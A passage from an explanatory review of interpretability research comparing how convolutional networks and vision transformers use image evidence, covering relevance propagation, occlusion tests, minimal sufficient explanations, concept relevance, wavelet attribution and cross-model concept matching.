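Kauffmann and colleagues also tested general-purpose models on eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish from ImageNet. CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner. For fish, all the models trained without labels responded to the people in the photographs, and CLIP especially to faces. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers built on each model. "Logo" means the researchers put the logo on every truck image, and "people" means they kept only fish images with people and rebalanced the classes. Barlow Twins is a training method similar to SimCLR.

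| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo | Fish, original | Fish, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

All four models use the ResNet-50 architecture, so the differences come from training. Writing and faces often help CLIP match images with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match random crops of a photograph, and a person in the middle of the picture makes the crops easy to match. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these artefacts come more from the learning method than from the data, though the two are hard to separate for CLIP, which was also trained on different images than the others.

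Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with the logo from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original images. The same change could lower accuracy on tasks where the text is real evidence, such as telling two products apart by their labels.

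## Transformers and convolutional networks compared by their explanations

Transformers and convolutional networks usually differ in both architecture and training, so it is hard to tell which causes a difference in their behaviour. Their relevance maps are also hard to compare because many attribution methods were designed for convolutional networks and work poorly on attention. Researchers have therefore developed propagation rules for transformers and compared the two designs by hiding parts of the image.

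### Why attention weights are not a relevance map

A typical vision transformer has one extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches. The last layer computes the class scores from this token alone. In each attention layer, the network computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The token's new content is a weighted sum of all the values, and the weights are

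softmax(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1.

The class token's attention weights show how heavily each patch is weighted when the patches are combined, but not what the patch contributes to the score, so they are not enough for a relevance map.

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of its value on the "sheep" score | Contribution |
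|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fleece | 0.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Dog | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 |

The grass has the largest weight, but nearly all of the score comes from the fleece. The weights are never negative, so they can't mark the dog as evidence against a sheep. They would also be the same for the class "dog", although the contributions would change.

Transformers have many attention layers, each with several sets of weights called heads. Attention rollout, a common way to combine them, averages the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix for the skip connection (which carries each token forward unchanged), and multiplies the matrices of all layers. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) objects that this assumes information flows linearly and ignores the network's nonlinear steps. Rollout also gives the same map for every class.

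### Propagating relevance through attention

An early application of LRP to transformers, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), measured which heads mattered in a machine translation model. It traced relevance only to the layer under study, not back to the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) traced relevance through all the layers of a vision transformer, which required solving two problems.

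One problem is that attention multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the image. If an output is u · v, the basic rule gives all of its relevance to u and all of it to v, so the total doubles. The other problem is that skip connections add two terms that can nearly cancel. If the terms are 1,000 and −999 and their sum has relevance 1, the rule gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999.

Chefer and colleagues rescale the two sides so that their totals are never negative and add up to the incoming relevance. In the example, each term receives about 0.5. The numbers stay small, but the term that counted against the class now has positive relevance.

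To build the map, the method multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, drops negative products and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers as in rollout. The map depends on the class because the gradient does. It has one value per patch, or 14 × 14 values for a standard image, and the method enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

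The table shows their results for a ViT with 16 × 16 patches. The first two columns give the network's average accuracy (%) as they masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels. The last column shows how well the map overlaps with the object's outline. "Partial LRP" uses only the last attention layer's relevance, following the 2019 translation study.

| Method | Most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object (%) |
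|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the last layer | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 | 40.8 |
| LRP, standard rule | 41.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 |
| Partial LRP | 19.6 | 50.5 | 57.9 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

With the standard LRP rule, masking the most relevant pixels first gave nearly the same result as masking the least relevant first, so the map contained almost no information about what the transformer used. Applying the same rule to a transformer and a convolutional network would therefore mostly compare the quality of the maps. Rollout did well despite its flaws, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, which a map can find even if it ignores the class.

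Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this method keeps only positive evidence and yields something closer to a squared relevance than to shares of the score. It also produces checkerboard patterns. Their own method stays closer to the original LRP and adds new rules for the parts of a transformer that the standard rules don't fit. For the softmax, input i receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

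where xᵢ is the input, sᵢ the corresponding output and Rᵢ′ that output's relevance. With inputs 1 and 0, the outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. If their relevances are 2 and 0, the first input receives 2 − 0.73 · 2 = 0.54 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 1.46 goes to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues justify this bias by pointing out that a softmax over N inputs gives 1/N even when all inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs.

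They also found that maps for vision transformers were much noisier than those for language models. To reduce the noise, they used the γ rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, in the linear layers of vision transformers only. They report that their method beats the alternatives they tested, including on vision transformers.

According to *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025), earlier LRP methods for transformers also ignored position. Attention treats its inputs as an unordered set, so a transformer has to add information about where each patch lies. Many models do this by adding a position vector to each patch's vector. If an entry of the sum has relevance 6, and the patch contributed 2 to its value and the position contributed 1, the patch should receive 4 of the relevance and the position 2, but the earlier methods dropped the position's share.

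This omission matters for shape, since the arrangement of an object's parts depends partly on where the patches are. In example images for DeiT, the relevance of position covered whole objects, such as a snake or a shark, whereas AttnLRP highlighted a few separate patches. This difference comes from the method, so the AttnLRP maps do not show that DeiT uses only isolated details. Bakish and colleagues expect position to matter more for objects with a usual setting, such as boats on water, but they did not test this.

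Adding position improved every result in tests that masked the least relevant pixels first, but made half of the results slightly worse in tests that masked the most relevant pixels first. The new maps may therefore be better at identifying pixels a transformer doesn't need than at ranking the pixels it relies on most.

Other recent work tries to make LRP less dependent on the architecture. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records when it runs a network, with the aim of a single implementation for any model. A shared implementation would not guarantee equally good maps across architectures, however, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) addresses the disagreement between LRP and directly testing the effect of removing one input at a time.

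### Accuracy with missing patches

Hiding parts of an image avoids the need for propagation rules. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) divided ImageNet photographs into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and set some to zero. When they removed half of the patches at random, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, still reached 70%. The larger DeiT-B reached 37% with 90% of the patches missing.

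Naseer and colleagues also compared each network's final features before and after removing half the image patches. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. Transformers were also more robust when the missing patches came mainly from the object or mainly from the background. The researchers attribute this to attention, which lets a transformer adjust which parts of the image it combines. In the later layers of DeiT-B, attention concentrated on the patches still visible.

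Architecture probably explains less of the gap than its size suggests. The black squares coincide with the transformers' patches, so each patch is either intact or blank. A convolutional filter crosses the borders between squares and responds to edges that were not in the photograph. DeiT's training also uses heavy image alterations, which may prepare it for missing content. *MixPro* (2023) shows that such alterations matter, since a DeiT-S trained with a new way of mixing images was more accurate than the ordinary version at every level of occlusion.

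Even a fair test of this kind measures only how much of an image can be removed before a network stops classifying it correctly. A network could still classify an image correctly with half the patches missing because it relies on only a few of them or because it combines weak evidence from many.

### Comparison with human importance maps

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the maps of 84 networks with maps made by people. The human maps came mainly from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a photograph to help a VGG-16 network recognise the object. A pixel's importance is the probability that players clicked on it.

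The researchers used plain gradient maps for the networks because these maps are fast to compute and need no settings. They computed the rank correlation between a network's map and the human map for each image, then divided the result by 0.66, the average correlation between the maps of two groups of people.

| Network | Agreement with human maps (%) |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 38 |
| ViT | 28.7 |
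| ConvNeXt | 22 |
| BagNet-33 | 22 |
| ViT, after training on human maps | 72.6 |

Among networks without such training, DenseNet-121 had the highest agreement with people, at 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.25. Among the more accurate networks, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy, at 85.8%, but agreed with people no more than BagNet-33, which had an accuracy of 63%. People chose less of the background than the networks did and concentrated on parts such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel.

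These percentages don't show that convolutional networks or transformers as a group are closer to people, because ViT lies between two convolutional designs. A single map averaging all human clicks, which mostly marks the middle of the picture, also outperformed half of the networks in agreement with individual human maps. Gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution and are noisy in deep networks, so a low score may reflect a noisy map more than an unusual strategy. The human maps show what players thought would help a partner, which may differ from what the players used themselves.

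Fel and colleagues then trained networks to match both the image labels and the human maps. The ViT's agreement rose to 72.6% and its accuracy rose by 4 points, with no change to its architecture. The rise in agreement is unsurprising because the training targeted it directly. In a separate, more informative experiment, the researchers revealed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels and asked people and networks whether the image showed an animal. As more pixels were revealed, the retrained ViT's accuracy increased in a way more like people's, although its training had not included this task.

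### Minimal sufficient explanations

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) studied how a network combines its evidence, which neither a relevance map nor accuracy on damaged images shows. They searched for small sets of patches that are enough for a confident classification. Their paper, *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, appeared at CVPR in 2024.

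They divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid, which gives 49 patches. To test a set of patches N, they kept those patches and replaced the rest with a heavily blurred version of the photograph. If f(I) is the network's confidence in its predicted class for the full image, then N is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) when

f(N) ≥ 0.9 · f(I), and every smaller set within N stays below 0.9 · f(I)

If the network is 80% confident that the full photograph shows a sheep, an MSE must keep that confidence at 72% or higher. One image can have several MSEs, such as one with the head and another with the fleece and legs.

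The 49 patches can form about 560 trillion possible sets, far too many to test. Jiang and colleagues used beam search, which builds sets step by step, and kept only the five most promising sets at each step. The search can miss MSEs, so the counts below include only those it found.

They then removed one patch at a time from an MSE, measured the classifier's confidence again, and repeated this from each resulting set until the confidence fell below half of its value for the full image. A sub-explanation is a set of patches left after such removals, and they counted how many stayed above 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the original confidence.

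Suppose a sheep's head, fleece and legs form a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE). One network retains 90% of its confidence when it sees all three patches, 60% with any two and 30% with any one. Each of the three pairs therefore counts as a sub-explanation at the 50% threshold. Another network also retains 90% with all three patches, but only 20% if any one is removed, so it has no sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues call the first network's behaviour compositional. They call a network disjunctive if it needs few patches for a confident answer but can use any of several different sets.

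The table gives averages over the first 5,000 ImageNet evaluation images. Distilled transformers also learned to imitate a convolutional network's predictions. ResNet50-C2 is a ResNet-50 trained with modern image alterations.

| Network | MSEs per image | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations at 80% | Sub-explanations at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.93 | 7.17 | 27 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.76 | 7.28 | 54 | 297 |
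| ResNet50-C2 | 11.01 | 5.94 | 89 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.28 | 6.14 | 980 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.90 | 8.01 | 222 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 8.95 | 7.72 | 72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.22 | 5.77 | 58 | 468 |
| LeViT-256, distilled | 12.59 | 5.50 | 55 | 254 |

At the 50% threshold, ConvNeXt-T and the undistilled transformers have thousands of sub-explanations, while the other networks have hundreds. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, so convolution itself doesn't keep the count low. Jiang and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and undistilled transformers are compositional, while traditional convolutional networks and distilled transformers are more disjunctive.

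The disjunctive label fits the newer ResNets and the distilled transformers, which have many small MSEs. It fits older networks poorly because ResNet50 and VGG19 have fewer MSEs per image than Swin-T, and theirs are only slightly smaller. The contrast also depends on the threshold. At 80%, DeiT-S has fewer sub-explanations than ResNet50-C2, and it has more only after larger losses of confidence.

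These are averages, and Jiang and colleagues stress that any of the networks can show either behaviour on a particular image. For example, the newer convolutional networks and distilled transformers could confidently classify up to 20% of images from two patches, and the undistilled transformers could do so for about 10%.

### Normalisation and distillation

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T one element at a time. They first reduced the area that each layer combines and then replaced the normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each feature channel separately, using statistics from many images. Layer normalisation rescales all channels together within one image, and group normalisation rescales them in groups.

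| Network | Filter or window size | Normalisation | Sub-explanations at 50% | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 7 × 7 | Layer | 5,360 | 82.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3 | 3 × 3 | Layer | 3,090 | 81.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3-GN | 3 × 3 | Group | 7,477 | 82.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3-BN | 3 × 3 | Batch | 673 | 80.8 |
| Swin-T | 7 × 7 | Layer | 7,268 | 81.2 |
| Swin-T-4 | 4 × 4 in the first two stages | Layer | 4,276 | 81.1 |
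| Swin-T-4-GN | 4 × 4 in the first two stages | Group | 7,039 | 81.1 |
| Swin-T-4-BN | 4 × 4 in the first two stages | Batch | 943 | 80.6 |

Smaller filters or windows reduced the number of sub-explanations by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation reduced it by a further 78% in both networks, to a level close to that of the ResNets. Group normalisation raised it. The average size of an MSE in ConvNeXt-T-3 hardly changed with batch normalisation (6.56 patches before and 6.50 after), so MSE size doesn't explain the drop in the number of sub-explanations.

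Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation allows a few strong channels to dominate the prediction. Suppose four channels have the values 10, 0, 0 and 0. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which turns the 10 into about 1.7. If the first value were 100, the result would still be about 1.7, because the mean and standard deviation would grow in proportion. Batch normalisation instead uses a mean and standard deviation fixed after training. If these are 2 and 4 for the first channel, 10 becomes 2 and 100 becomes 24.5. Removing the patch that triggers such a channel removes most of the evidence for the prediction.

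In both architectures, the strongest channels in the last block stood out much more with batch normalisation. This supports the explanation, but the researchers did not limit the strong channels directly to see whether the sub-explanations returned.

Distillation, as well as normalisation, affects the count. It reduced the count for DeiT-S from 2,408 to 468, about as large a drop as batch normalisation caused, although the distilled network still uses layer normalisation. For PiT-S, another transformer, the count fell from 3,862 to 334. Imitating a convolutional network can therefore make a transformer behave like one in this respect.

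The count also varies between training runs. Over three runs with different random starting weights, DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations (standard deviation 1,257), while the distilled version averaged 432 (standard deviation 65). The effect of distillation is clearly larger than this variation. The repeated runs did not include the normalisation variants, but a 78% drop in two different architectures is unlikely to be due to chance.

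### What the counts measure

A set of eight patches has 2⁸ = 256 subsets, including itself and the empty set. Swin-T's MSEs contain eight patches on average, but it has about 817 sub-explanations per MSE (7,268 sub-explanations divided by 8.90 MSEs). Other networks also have more sub-explanations per MSE than an MSE of average size has subsets.

| Network | Sub-explanations per MSE | Subsets of an MSE of average size (rounded) |
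|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44 | 128 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 521 | 64 |
| Swin-T | 817 | 256 |
| DeiT-S | 269 | 256 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 46 | 64 |

A few large MSEs could explain the excess, because the number of subsets doubles with every added patch. If nine MSEs have 7 patches and one has 17, the average size is 8, but the large one has 131,072 subsets and the other nine have 1,152 in total. The supplement shows that MSE sizes vary widely and that undistilled transformers have more large MSEs. The mean number of subsets may therefore reflect a minority of images, and a median would describe a typical image.

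The other possible explanation is repeated counting. Removing the head and the legs in either order leaves the same set of patches, but a tree of removals contains that set twice. There are 56 ways to choose three of eight patches, but 336 sequences in which to remove them. The paper doesn't state whether repeated sets count once. If they count every time, the measure exaggerates differences, because the number of repetitions grows with each removal that a network tolerates. Counting each set once would probably still rank Swin-T above ResNet50, but by less than the factor of 24 in the table.

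A fairer measure would be the share of subsets that keep half the confidence, calculated separately for each number of removed patches. This would remove the effects of MSE size and repetition.

The filling used for hidden patches matters too. Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment for four networks with zeros instead of the blurred photograph.

| Network | Patches per MSE, blurred | Patches per MSE, zeros | Sub-explanations at 50%, blurred | Sub-explanations at 50%, zeros |
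|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

With zeros in place of blur, Swin-T still has the most sub-explanations, but its lead over ResNet50 shrinks from a factor of 24 to about 6. Its MSEs are now smaller than ResNet50's, the reverse of the original result. Some of the original sub-explanations may have depended on the blurred parts of the image, which still show the photograph's rough colours and layout. Zeros also have a drawback, because they add edges. The finding that transformers have more sub-explanations is thus fairly robust, but the size of the difference is not, and neither is the finding that they have larger MSEs.

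The results for VGG networks seem to conflict with the BagNet study, in which VGG-16 added up evidence from distant patches almost linearly. Jiang and colleagues describe convolutional networks as closer to logical AND and OR than to a sum. The results may differ because Brendel and Bethge measured the class score before the softmax, while Jiang and colleagues used the probability after it. Suppose a network's score for "sheep" is 4 points above that of its only rival, and each removed patch lowers this lead by 2. Removing three patches one at a time lowers the probability of "sheep" from 98% to 88%, 50% and then 12%, even though each patch has the same effect on the score. A low count can therefore reflect how a network turns scores into probabilities as well as how it combines patches.

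### Cross-testing

Two networks could need the same number of patches but use different parts of the image. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues made a relevance map from one network and tested it on another, using the insertion test starting from a blurred image. They made the maps with iGOS++, a perturbation method that searches for a small region on which the network's confidence depends.

They adjusted each score (s) for the second network's average confidence in intact images (t) and in fully blurred ones (b), using (s − b)/(t − b). If s is 0.66, t is 0.8 and b is 0.1, the adjusted score is 0.56/0.7 = 0.8.

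| Map made from | Tested on VGG19 | Tested on ResNet50 | Tested on ConvNeXt-T | Tested on Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ResNet50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

ConvNeXt-T scores 0.82 on regions chosen for VGG19, but VGG19 scores only 0.65 on regions chosen for ConvNeXt-T. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks use fewer features, which are probably a subset of those that newer networks use. This would fit the finding that heatmaps from BagNets, which are limited to small patches, did well at locating the evidence that several other networks used.

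VGG19 may also be worse at recognising incomplete images. The adjustment accounts for its confidence in intact and fully blurred photographs, but not for how well it recognises partly blurred ones. The ConvNeXt-T maps also contribute to the asymmetry, because they transfer less well to Swin-T than the VGG19 maps do.

With Score-CAM, another attribution method, ConvNeXt-T did better on VGG19's map (0.75) than on its own (0.63). Its own map should contain at least as much of the evidence it uses, so the Score-CAM map for ConvNeXt-T must have been poor. The Score-CAM results also showed the asymmetry between the two networks, but they only weakly support the subset explanation.

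Jiang and colleagues also plotted the networks by the similarity of their scores. Older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXts, transformers and distilled transformers formed rough groups, with the distilled transformers closer to the convolutional networks than the other transformers were. The ConvNeXt with batch normalisation was grouped with the other ConvNeXts. So although normalisation greatly changed how well the network handled missing patches, it apparently had much less effect on which regions the network used.

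Networks of the same design also differ. Maps from one Swin-T scored 0.87 on average when tested on a Swin-T trained from different starting weights, compared with 0.94 on the same network. Maps from ResNet50 scored 0.82. Two training runs of Swin-T therefore differ by more than half as much as ResNet50 and Swin-T appear to.

The researchers averaged the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and ResNet50-C2 and reached 82.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.1% for the best of the three alone. This suggests that the networks make partly different errors. However, averaging networks of a single design usually helps too, and the paper does not report a result for that case.

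## Attributing decisions to concepts and spatial frequencies

Cross-testing can show that two networks depend on the same part of a photograph, such as a sheep's flank, but not whether they use the same feature there. Several newer methods are designed to identify the feature as well as locate it.

### Concept relevance propagation

A channel is the grid of outputs that one filter produces. In later layers, channels often respond to something people can recognise, such as fur. LRP gives every channel a share of the score on the way back to the pixels, but the finished map adds all these shares together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep them separate. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), adds a switch to the basic LRP rule at one layer:

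Rᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ · (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here δⱼ is 1 for units in the selected channel and 0 for all others. Below this layer, LRP continues as usual, so the map shows only the relevance that passed through that channel. Suppose a channel for curls has relevance 5, one for pale colour has 3 and one for curved edges has 1, and all of this relevance ends up on the sheep's flank. LRP assigns the flank a relevance of 9, while CRP produces three maps with totals of 5, 3 and 1.

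Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel detects by looking for the images in which it received the most relevance for a class and cropping them to the relevant region. Earlier methods chose the images that activated the channel most, which can be misleading. Four channels in a VGG-16 network responded to buttons and keys and were active in similar places on a photograph of a remote control, so activation alone would have suggested that they were redundant. But the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", the one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had no relevance. For "laptop", the signs of the relevance scores were nearly reversed.

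### A woodpecker and a watermark

One example is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with a spotted breast. The ordinary LRP map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. This does little to explain how the network identified the species, because its maps highlight the head or upper body for almost any bird.

CRP traced the score to channels that the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes", "dots" and "elongated dots and stripes". Relevance for the dots was on the body, and relevance for the stripes was on the wings. When the researchers added up the relevance in each map, the dotted texture contributed the most. This was probably hard to see in the ordinary map because the dots cover a large area, so each pixel receives little relevance, while the eye and the red stripe are small and stand out. The "red spot" channel also responded to red in the tail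 feathers, which suggests that it depends more on colour than on the shape or position of the stripe.

This is the kind of explanation that pixel maps of sheep could not provide, but it covers only one photograph. The researchers also named the channels by looking at example images, relying on what they call their "subjective understanding". They did not remove the dots from the bird to measure how far the score would fall.

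They did intervene on the network in another example, a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. They found the channels with the most relevance on the watermark and set 20 of them to zero, one after another. The watermark had helped the network, but the safe was still recognisable without it. One of these channels, number 361, was also relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener", whose photographs contained similar watermarks, some of them hard to see. Unlike clustering whole relevance maps, searching by channel works even if the artefact's position varies between images. Channel 361 also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiderwebs, so deleting it could make the network worse at recognising other classes.

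Achtibat and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. Participants who guessed would be right half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered (%) | Correct when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
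| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients maps did worst but were the most confident, while those who saw CRP did best but found the explanations least clear. All participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study does not show how well people would find an unknown one.

### Dividing an image by scale

CRP explains a decision in terms of a network's channels, which differ from one network to another. Scale is easier to compare across networks because it is a property of the image. A wavelet transform represents an image as coefficients, each describing a change in brightness at one position and scale.

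The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, uses averages and differences. For a row of four pixels with values 8, 6, 3 and 1, the averages of the two pairs are 7 and 2, and the pixels in each pair differ from their average by 1. These two deviations are the fine detail. The average of 7 and 2 is 4.5, and they differ from it by 2.5, which is the coarse detail. The numbers 4.5, 2.5, 1 and 1 are enough to restore the row. The first pixel, for example, is 4.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 8. If the row crossed from pale fleece to dark grass, the coarse detail would describe the border, and the fine detail would describe the curls of fleece and blades of grass.

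*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the wavelet scale attribution method (WCAM), which perturbs an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. WCAM weakens random groups of coefficients, converts the result back into an image and records the classifier's score. For each group, it estimates how much of the variation in the score depends on that group, alone or in combination with others.

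Counting combinations helps when evidence appears twice, as in the example of the two tufts of wool, where occlusion marked neither tuft. If random masks hide each tuft half the time, WCAM's measure assigns two thirds of the variation to each. The shares add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The method is slow because, with the recommended settings of 784 groups and 8 samples, it runs the classifier 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 times per image.

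In a photograph of a fox, a pixel map highlighted an ear and a hind leg. WCAM showed that the ear mattered at two scales: 1 to 2 pixels, which the researchers interpret as fur, and 2 to 4 pixels, which they interpret as the ear's shape. The leg mattered only at 4 to 8 pixels, which they call its overall shape. But the usual input is 224 pixels wide, so 8 pixels is less than 4% of the image's width, and detail at that scale is evidence of local contour at most, not of the fox's outline.

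*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method, the wavelet attribution method (WAM). WAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient. One version applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients instead of the pixels. Adding up the results at each scale shows how much that scale contributed. For an elephant, the trunk and ears mattered at fine, intermediate and coarse scales.

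Kasmi and colleagues are only partly right to suggest that wavelets reveal what a model uses as well as where, because scale is not the same as texture or shape. A sharp outline contains fine detail, and a zebra's stripes are a coarse texture. The choice of wavelet also affects whether a scale is described as "edge" or "texture", though not how important that scale is at a given place. Haar wavelets emphasise sharp edges, while the smoother Daubechies wavelets bring out more of the texture.

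### Which scales networks use

WAM showed that, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ResNets did. WCAM had earlier shown that networks with adversarial or other robust training relied more on coarse scales. This agrees with earlier studies that removed frequencies from images.

A preference for coarse scales is not necessarily learned, though. When Kasmi and colleagues replaced a ResNet-18's weights with untrained ones, layer by layer, the importance of the scales changed less than the importance of locations within them. Their explanation is that even random networks tend to favour low frequencies. A comparison of architectures should therefore include an untrained version of each network.

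Kasmi and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of coefficients that preserves a network's score. They could often set up to 90% of the coefficients to zero, and the remaining images seemed to show mostly texture, which they relate to the texture bias of ImageNet networks. The evidence for texture comes from the example images rather than the 90% figure, since one could also reach 90% by discarding most of the fine detail. In a two-dimensional wavelet transform, the finest scale holds three quarters of all coefficients and the next finest almost another fifth.

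There is much less evidence comparing convolutional networks with transformers. Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM on ResNet, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and the transformer DeiT, but they compared how well the maps predicted changes in the model's score. On insertion minus deletion, one version of WAM scored 0.438 for ResNet and 0.423 for DeiT, which does not show whether DeiT relies more on coarse form.

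In the 2023 paper, Kasmi and colleagues listed the importance of every scale for each photograph and measured the distance between the lists for different photographs. The lists for two photographs of the same class differed about as much as those for two random photographs. The researchers conclude that neither convolutional networks nor transformers use the same scales consistently within a class.

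Part of this variation could come from the photographs. At twice the distance, the sheep's curls are half as wide in pixels, so a network that always uses curls would appear to switch to a finer scale. An average for each architecture would hide these differences unless the objects were about the same size.

### Matching concepts between a ResNet and a transformer

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared the internal features of a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S, both trained on ImageNet and about equally accurate. For each class, they cut photographs into patches and recorded each network's activations near the output. They then approximated the activations as

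A ≈ U · W

Each row of W is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across patches, and U gives the strength of each concept in each patch. Ten concepts per class were extracted from each network.

To test whether the transformer shares one of the ResNet's concepts, a linear model was trained to predict that concept's strength from the transformer's activations. The similarity score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is more reliable than matching the two networks' lists of concepts directly, because one list might combine a dog's ears and snout in a single concept while the other separates them, even though both networks contain the same information.

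The method worked in a test with a known answer. The researchers trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked the Common Eider, a sea duck, and another on photographs in which the square appeared equally often in every class. The first network had a concept for the square, and that concept's similarity to the second network was close to zero. Two other concepts for the same bird remained highly similar to the second network.

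Most concepts in ResNet-50 and ViT-S had medium or high similarity across the two models, typically above 0.6. But for "barbell", the ResNet had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that could not be accurately predicted from the transformer's activations. The predicted values were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures with people. For "strawberry", the transformer had a concept for mixed fruit that the ResNet lacked. Both examples concern context rather than texture or shape, since hands and other fruit are not part of the labeled object.

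Kondapaneni and colleagues measured each concept's importance by its contribution to the class score, using a version of Integrated Gradients. They also replaced a concept's actual strengths with those predicted from the other network and checked whether the classification changed. Poor predictions had little effect on the scores unless the concept was important. The mixed-fruit concept had one of the lowest similarities among those that made a meaningful difference.

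These results do not show that convolutional networks in general rely on hands or that transformers rely on mixed fruit. Two ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights had highly similar concepts, which suggests that chance has a limited effect, but that test used a different network and dataset. The conclusion that the ResNet ignores mixed fruit entirely is also too strong, since a linear model may miss information present in another form. Cutting the photographs into patches makes it hard to find concepts for an object's whole outline, so the method may understate differences in how the networks use global shape.

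### One dictionary for three models

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) learned one set of concepts for several models at once in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder converts a model's activations into a long list of concept strengths, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list. In the universal version, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share the same concepts. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model produces the concept strengths, and every decoder uses them to rebuild its own model's activations. This favours concepts that the models have in common.

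The method was applied to three models: DINOv2, trained without labels; SigLIP, trained on captions; and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. Because all three are vision transformers, differences between them reflect training more than architecture.

The 6,144 concepts included several that appeared in all three models, such as the colours yellow and blue, curves, thin wiry objects, dog faces and open animal jaws. To measure how widely each concept was shared, the researchers counted how often it was active in each model and used the counts to compute a score between 0 and 1. A concept active equally often in all three models scores 1, while one active equally often in two and never in the third scores log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, so many concepts seem to be shared by all three models and many others mainly by two.

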